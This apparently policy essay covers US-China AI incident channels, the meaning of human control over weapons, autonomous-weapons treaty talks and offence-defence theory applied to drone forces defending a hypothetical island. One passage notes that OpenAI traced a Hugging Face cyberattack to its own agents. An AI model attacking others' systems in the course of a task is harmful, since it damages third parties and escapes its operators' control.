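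The Chinese account of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

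Lonergan argues that the September agreement should not count as arms control because it doesn't restrain AI development, change the balance of power, or provide for verification or enforcement. She prefers to judge it by whether it reduces secrecy and helps the two governments communicate. She also sees a common interest, since both governments worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, although China's leaders also see AI as a threat to the regime and the party.

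That standard is fair and modest. To meet it, the two countries need a working channel and officials who use it while the rivalry continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China protested.

### What the incident channel would need

Bessent said in November that the US-China channel on AI was still being built. It would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. This assumes that each government knows what its country's models have done.

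Governments may often not know about incidents at their own AI companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary White House accord that leading companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no single specialised body for AI safety.

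OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and until then there would have been little information to send through a channel. Jiang's proposal would let a government report that it is still investigating. An honest "we don't know yet" is less reassuring than a denial, but it can't later prove false and make the next message less credible.

The content of a message also affects how much the other side should believe it. Suppose the victim of a cyberattack thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. After an accident, the other government would call to explain 90 per cent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would make the same call as a cover story 60 per cent of the time. The call should raise the victim's estimate that it was an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the caller also hands over the program's logs and the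 means to shut it down, which a deliberate attacker would do perhaps 10 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a useful channel has to carry technical help as well as assurances. The companies hold most of what such help would require.

Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere.

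The refusals had different causes. In 2001 officials may have been waiting for their leaders to agree on a position, the delay Freeman expects in an AI crisis. In 2023 the refusal was itself a message. Better equipment would solve neither problem, but separating technical contacts from political ones would help. A duty officer could then receive a warning about a runaway program without anyone in Beijing appearing to excuse American behaviour.

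Regular practice would also help Washington and Beijing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". Operators tested the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow every day, and the US and Soviet navies met every year even when relations were bad. Washington and Beijing could rehearse a fictional AI incident once a month, which would quickly show who answers and what they are allowed to say.

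The armed forces may need their own version of the AI channel, because its main American voice has been Bessent, a finance minister, and incidents involving commercial models differ from a drone firing on a ship. The two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A collision between uncrewed aircraft could fall under either arrangement, so officials should decide beforehand which line to use.

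Sisson's rule that only people may start cyberattacks on the most sensitive systems would leave fewer incidents for governments to explain through Jiang's proposed hotline. It would also make the hotline more useful, because a government known to follow the rule would be more believable when it reported that an attack had been unauthorised.

### What "human control" permits

Two governments can sign the same statement on human control and build very different forces, and both could still say that a human had made the decision to attack. One might require an officer to approve every shot, while the other might let an officer send a swarm into a 50-kilometre square for a day, with permission to attack any armoured vehicle it finds.

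American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary from one weapon to another. China told the UN talks in 2018 that the weapons of concern have all five of the characteristics it listed, including no human intervention at any point while they operate and no way to terminate them once they start. A drone that chooses its own targets but that operators can switch off would fall outside that description. The Chinese government could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons while fielding weapons that many other governments would call autonomous.

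The 2024 nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. A leader who orders a launch because an algorithm has wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles would still have maintained human control under the statement. The Soviet Perimeter system would also comply, in the version where an official in a bunker had the last word. The American commitment of 2022 is broader because it covers all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

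Human control is a more meaningful requirement if it means that a person can actually understand, authorise and stop a use of force. The Patriot crews of 2003 could authorise and stop an engagement, but they did not understand that what their screen showed as a missile was a friendly aircraft. The pilot of a Ukrainian target-locking drone understands and authorises the attack, but may be unable to stop it once jamming cuts the link.

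Losing the ability to stop autonomous weapons matters most when leaders want to end a war. CNAS notes that British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. An autonomous submarine out of radio contact could likewise keep attacking after a ceasefire, and the other side might think the ceasefire was a trick.

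Time is the other practical limit. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, a single team approving every target would have had less than three minutes for each, while ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour. With the same software and official policy, the review could therefore be careful or perfunctory, depending on how many people did it.

More time does not guarantee a better check either. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers accept about 65 per cent of the wrong ones, as the students in the automation-bias experiment did, they will approve 32 or 33. An officer judging a distant building also usually has nothing as reliable as the students' gauges to check against.

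A stronger agreement would replace a general phrase about human control with specific duties that outsiders could at least ask about. It might require a second source of evidence that does not pass through the same software, a limit on how many targets each person reviews per hour, or an automatic return to base after a set time without contact. Governments would find such an agreement much harder to sign, because each duty rules out something that some armed force wants to do.

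### Binding limits and their opponents

Most UN members have moved towards binding rules faster than the states with the most advanced weapons. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 100 states voted in favour and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. Both countries also opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a November 2025 committee vote, with 156 states in favour and five against. The United States had voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. General Assembly resolutions do not bind any state.

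The detailed talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's drafts combine a ban on weapons that no one could use lawfully with rules for human judgement and control over the rest. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even if the group agreed on the elements, states would still have to negotiate a treaty, and each would then decide whether to join.

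Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law covers them and that states have not agreed how to define them. India has called a treaty premature. American governments of both parties have preferred voluntary standards and national reviews, and Trump has insisted for most of his term that regulating AI would hold back American companies and help China. Other opponents, including Ferguson, doubt that anyone could verify a treaty.

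Chinese commentators object to negotiating as if China, the United States and Russia were equals. China's nuclear arsenal is far smaller than the other two, so such negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The weaker side in any rivalry also has more to lose from openness, because secrecy may help protect its forces.

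On escalation, the argument from existing law is the weakest of these. Humanitarian law limits whom a weapon may attack and how much it may harm civilians, but a lawful attack can still start a war. The argument about verification is much stronger.

An inspector may be unable to see a change in software. The Ukrainian drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen might need only an update to choose the target itself, and it would look the same. Inspectors could read the code, but the state could load another version the next day. Other states can check compliance with rules of the road by watching the drone's behaviour, but a state could keep a second setting for wartime that nobody had seen in use.

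This matters more when a state would gain more by cheating. CNAS argues that cheating on a promise to keep human control over nuclear launch would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep that control. A state that cheated on a ban on drones that select their own targets would gain much more, because it could turn on target selection as soon as jamming began and have an immediate advantage.

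Horowitz and Scharre recognise that the promise about nuclear launch may push a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike to launch on an uncertain warning, because it would have to give up a system like Perimeter. Better-protected communications would reduce that pressure, but a poorer nuclear state may not be able to afford them.

Limits are easiest to check when they apply to something visible. A bomber with a cockpit looks different from one without, so a ban on uncrewed nuclear aircraft would be far easier to monitor than a ban on an algorithm. When CNAS proposed such a ban in 2021, it knew of no nuclear state that deployed an uncrewed submarine, fighter or bomber with nuclear weapons. A state would therefore have to give up a planned weapon rather than a deployed one, which is usually easier because factories, crews and budgets do not yet depend on it.

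## Choosing forces that deter without inviting attack

A defence ministry can decide what to buy, where to base it and what its software may do without a rival's agreement. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the effect of such choices depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a rival can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. These two conditions combine into the four situations in the table. The last column applies his scheme to AI, and only the submarine example is adapted from his own.

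| Advantage | Can rivals tell the forces apart? | What Jervis expected | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Arms races, and crises that turn into wars | Long-range strike drones at exposed bases on both sides |
| Defence | No | Some mutual fear, but both sides can be fairly safe | Drones that can raid a city but do better against advancing troops |
| Attack | Yes | Aggression is possible, but with warning | Missile submarines on both sides, and AI that tracks them well |
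| Defence | Yes | Very stable | Short-range coastal craft, or turrets that shoot down drones |

In the first situation, even a peaceful state buys the weapons an aggressor would buy, because attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Europe before 1914 behaved much like this. Yet Jervis thought the technology of the time favoured defence, and that Europe would have been in the safest situation if its leaders had understood this. Leaders could misjudge AI in the same way. If generals on both sides believe drone swarms will decide a war in its first hour, they will prepare to strike early even if the swarms would fail.

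### Why software blurs the difference

Jervis describes a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Few weapons fit this description neatly. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, for example, protected its forces as they attacked Israel in 1973. Range is still a useful guide, because ships that cannot go far from port are good only for coastal defence. It also matters where a weapon is vulnerable. A drone that is easy to destroy on the ground creates a reason to strike first, but one that is easy to shoot down in flight does not.

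When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a peaceful state gets some warning of an attack, because an aggressor first has to build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise. Software can remove much of that warning, because outsiders cannot see an update. For example, if software alone keeps a fleet of patrol drones on its own side of a strait, an update could turn the fleet into an attacking force overnight.

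Woodrow Wilson once wanted to arm American merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. Anyone on a passing ship could have seen where the guns were. A ministry that wants its forces to look defensive should likewise build the limits into the hardware where it can, because a software update cannot extend the range of a boat that holds only enough fuel for 80 kilometres.

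### Restraint as self-interest

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling proposed a nuclear force that would be good at waiting out a crisis, surviving a surprise attack and retaliating afterwards, but not at starting a war. He thought this policy might make sense even for one side alone, because such a force does not have to react quickly to a doubtful warning. The policy would be worth more if the rival adopted it too.

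Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, they say that nearly every aim of arms control is also an urgent aim of a country's own military plans. A better-protected command network, for example, helps its owner fight and also makes a panicked launch less likely.

Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival notices it. Schelling observed that informal limits work best when they are simple and complete. In 1960 the superpowers were observing a pause in nuclear testing without a signed agreement, and he thought a total pause would last longer than one that allowed some tests. By the same reasoning, "no nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft" is a better limit than "no nuclear weapons on highly autonomous aircraft", because nobody has to argue about what "highly" means.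 He also thought a government could convey its reasons to an enemy by explaining its military budget honestly at home. A minister who tells parliament that new drones are for coastal defence won't reassure a rival if his generals boast that the drones can reach its capital.

### Three forces for one strait

A hypothetical island lies 150 kilometres from a larger neighbour that claims it. The neighbour needs 200 ships to invade and would have to call off the invasion if it lost 50. The island can afford one of three forces.

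- **Massed drones:** 1,000 long-range strike drones at four bases. They can hit ports and airfields on the mainland, and on average it takes five to disable a ship.
- **Dispersed craft:** 1,000 uncrewed boats and small aircraft in 200 sheds, trucks and fishing harbours. They can travel 80 kilometres, too short a distance to reach the mainland, and it takes ten to disable a ship.
- **Automatic launch:** the massed drones again, except that a base which loses contact with headquarters launches its drones at mainland targets without an order.

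Suppose that a surprise missile attack would destroy 90 per cent of the massed drones but only 40 per cent of the dispersed craft. Suppose also that each base or site has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing by mistake, and each base a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of losing contact through an ordinary fault. All these figures are invented.

| Test | Massed drones | Dispersed craft | Automatic launch |
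|---|---|---|---|
| Ships disabled if the island is not hit first | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Ships disabled after a surprise attack | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Temptation to strike first | High | Low | Highest |
| Chance of a mistaken launch in a 30-day crisis | 1% | 45% | 12% |
| Size of a mistaken launch | 250 drones | 5 craft | 250 drones |
| Visible defensive purpose | Weak | Strong, if the neighbour can confirm the range | Weak |

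The massed drones are the strongest force if they are intact, but the weakest once they have been attacked. By striking first, the neighbour can succeed in a landing that would otherwise certainly fail. The island also gains by striking first, because it can send 1,000 drones against ships in port today or perhaps 100 against ships at sea tomorrow. *F*/*S*, the level of fear at which a state prefers to attack, is therefore low for both sides. With the dispersed craft, the invasion fails even if the neighbour strikes first, and the island has no weapons that can reach the mainland.

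Automatic launch does little to solve the island's problem, because missiles could destroy the drones on the ground before they launch. It helps only if the neighbour attacks headquarters or the communication links first, so a careful attacker would start with the bases. Automatic launch would also give the neighbour a new reason to attack the bases in a crisis, since a broken cable could trigger an attack by 250 drones.

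The dispersed force does worse on error than its supporters might expect. It has 50 times as many places where something can go wrong, so a mistake is far more likely. But the mistake would probably damage one ship at most, and the commander has time to contain it. Missiles could cross the strait in minutes, so if an alarm sounds, the commander of a massed base must launch or risk losing nearly everything, while the commander of the dispersed craft can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

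Hiding the boats also makes it harder to show that they are defensive. The island could still display a few and test their range in public, while keeping the locations of the rest secret.

All of this depends on the craft staying hidden. If the neighbour could destroy more than half of them, the survivors would disable fewer than 50 ships and the invasion would go ahead. AI could make losses on that scale possible. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) cites a Defense Science Board study which found that networks combining intelligence with battle management are well suited to finding missile batteries in the field. Davis was discussing American attacks on Russian and Chinese batteries, but an invader could hunt an island's launchers in the same way.

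A shared software fault could also disable craft in all 200 places at once. Generous and colleagues point out that AI makes it easy to try a huge number of ways to defeat a system, and an attacker needs only one that works. The island could reduce this risk by buying craft with different software from several makers, though they would be harder to command together.

### Denial in the Black Sea

The best evidence that uncrewed craft can deny the sea to a larger navy comes from Ukraine, which had almost no warships left soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. Its missiles and explosive drone boats drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to ports further east. Ukraine says the boats sank a missile corvette and a large landing ship in February 2024. By then merchant ships were again carrying grain from Odesa without Russia's consent.

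Ukraine's drone boats achieved a remarkable result against Russia's fleet for such cheap weapons, but this does not settle the case for denial. Missiles also contributed by sinking the flagship, the Moskva, and Turkey's closure of its straits to warships made it hard for Russia to send replacements. Because Ukraine built up its drone boats during the war, their success shows that denial can work in battle, but not that it would have deterred the invasion.

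The boats also had the range to attack Russian ships at Novorossiysk, hundreds of kilometres from the coast that Ukraine held. A country already under invasion has no reason to look harmless, but if the island in the example bought the same boats, its forces would look much less clearly defensive.

Jervis's account of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war is also a reason for caution. The first studies suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defence. Later studies cast doubt on this, and five years after the war Jervis thought no firm judgement was possible.

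### Promises and deliveries for the Pacific

American commanders have hoped to slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by filling the strait with uncrewed weapons. No war has yet tested the idea there, so the case for it depends largely on how many suitable weapons would be within reach when fighting began.

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. It aimed to field large numbers of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose (Brookings, 2025), with a target of multiple thousands within 18 to 24 months (DefenseScoop, 2025). In December 2024 an official said the programme was on track to meet that target (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*). When the deadline came, the military had apparently received hundreds.

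The exact number of drones delivered is classified. The Washington Times (2025) reports that supporters think Replicator achieved a more important aim, changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. MeriTalk reports that the programme had put thousands more drones on contract. That may well help deterrence later. But a rival deciding whether to attack this year has to worry only about the drones that have arrived, and a large order due in two years could give it a reason to attack before they do.

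Besides the problem of money, some systems were unreliable and others existed only as concepts when officials chose them, according to Responsible Statecraft, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. The island's ministry would face the same difficulty if it bought from several suppliers to avoid a shared fault.

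The next programme, Drone Dominance, aims for larger numbers. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* reports the official account, from June 2026, that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 attack drones and planned to field more than 200,000 by 2027. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026), citing the programme's public leaderboard, counts 20,000 ordered and about 3,000 shipped. The 30,000 figure seems to include a company that had not yet received a contract.

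The range of the drones matters as much as their number. The drone that scored highest in the programme's first competition trails a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Such a drone, launched from Taiwan's shore, could hit landing craft near the beach but not transports in the middle of the strait.

In 2026 the Pentagon had sent more than 25,000 systems to its Middle East command by November, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Over 24,000 were for defence against drones, and only a little over 100 were uncrewed boats or underwater vessels. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the responsible office plans to extend deliveries to the Indo-Pacific. Classified stocks could be different, but the public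 record shows growing production, mostly of equipment that could not stop an invasion fleet far from shore.

### Distant allies

A purely defensive force may protect its owner and leave an ally exposed. Under the naval treaties of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. These limits made each country safer at home. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". But as Jervis notes, Japan could still take the Philippines, then an American possession, and it invaded them in December 1941.

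West Berlin was a harder case of the same problem, because it lay deep inside East Germany and any relief force would have had to attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a July 1961 memo in which Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten Soviet leaders rather than win a battle. According to the essay, this advice is hard to reconcile with Schelling's case for stability. The two can coexist only if a government accepts some risk of nuclear war on its ally's behalf.

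The least provocative way to protect an ally across a strait from its neighbour is probably to help it acquire enough short-range craft of its own. The craft have to arrive before a crisis, since a blockade could stop later shipments. The distant protector may still need long-range forces to break that blockade, and these will not reassure the neighbour.

### Lost contact and the look of weakness

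Dispersed craft also need a fallback when an enemy jams their radio links. One answer is more autonomy, which brings back some of the risks of automatic launch. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem at short range, because it carries commands and video without radio. Tech Times reports that the cable-guided drone kept working under jamming that made radio-controlled competitors lose control.

The ministry could program a craft that loses contact further out to return to a waiting area and attack only ships that come within, say, 20 kilometres of the beach. Losing contact would then make the force less dangerous to a neighbour that stays away. But an invader could cross most of the strait more safely by jamming the craft's communications.

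A rival may also see restraint as weakness, as the deterrence model predicts an aggressor will. During the Cold War, some Americans argued that letting the Soviet Union build more missiles would make it look as if the United States had given up, even if American submarines were safe. Jervis replied that such impressions depend partly on what a government says. If it consistently explains that extra missiles bring no advantage, a rival gains less from having them. This argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for drones, because a few surviving submarines can do unacceptable damage, while nobody knows how many drone boats are enough.

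A ministry can answer part of this objection by limiting the reach of its forces rather than their number, since ten thousand short-range craft do not look weak. They may still alarm a neighbour for political reasons, if it fears that an island it cannot invade will declare formal independence. Defences can also give their owner more freedom to act elsewhere. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, France could not enter and Central European states would change their foreign policies.

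A peaceful state may still need some offensive weapons, for instance to retake ground lost in the first days of a war. Jervis suggested that it might wait to buy them until war seemed likely. Waiting is more plausible with cheap drones than it was with tanks and bombers, but only for a country whose factories can deliver them within months. The Pentagon's Replicator drone program had two years and apparently fell far short of its target.
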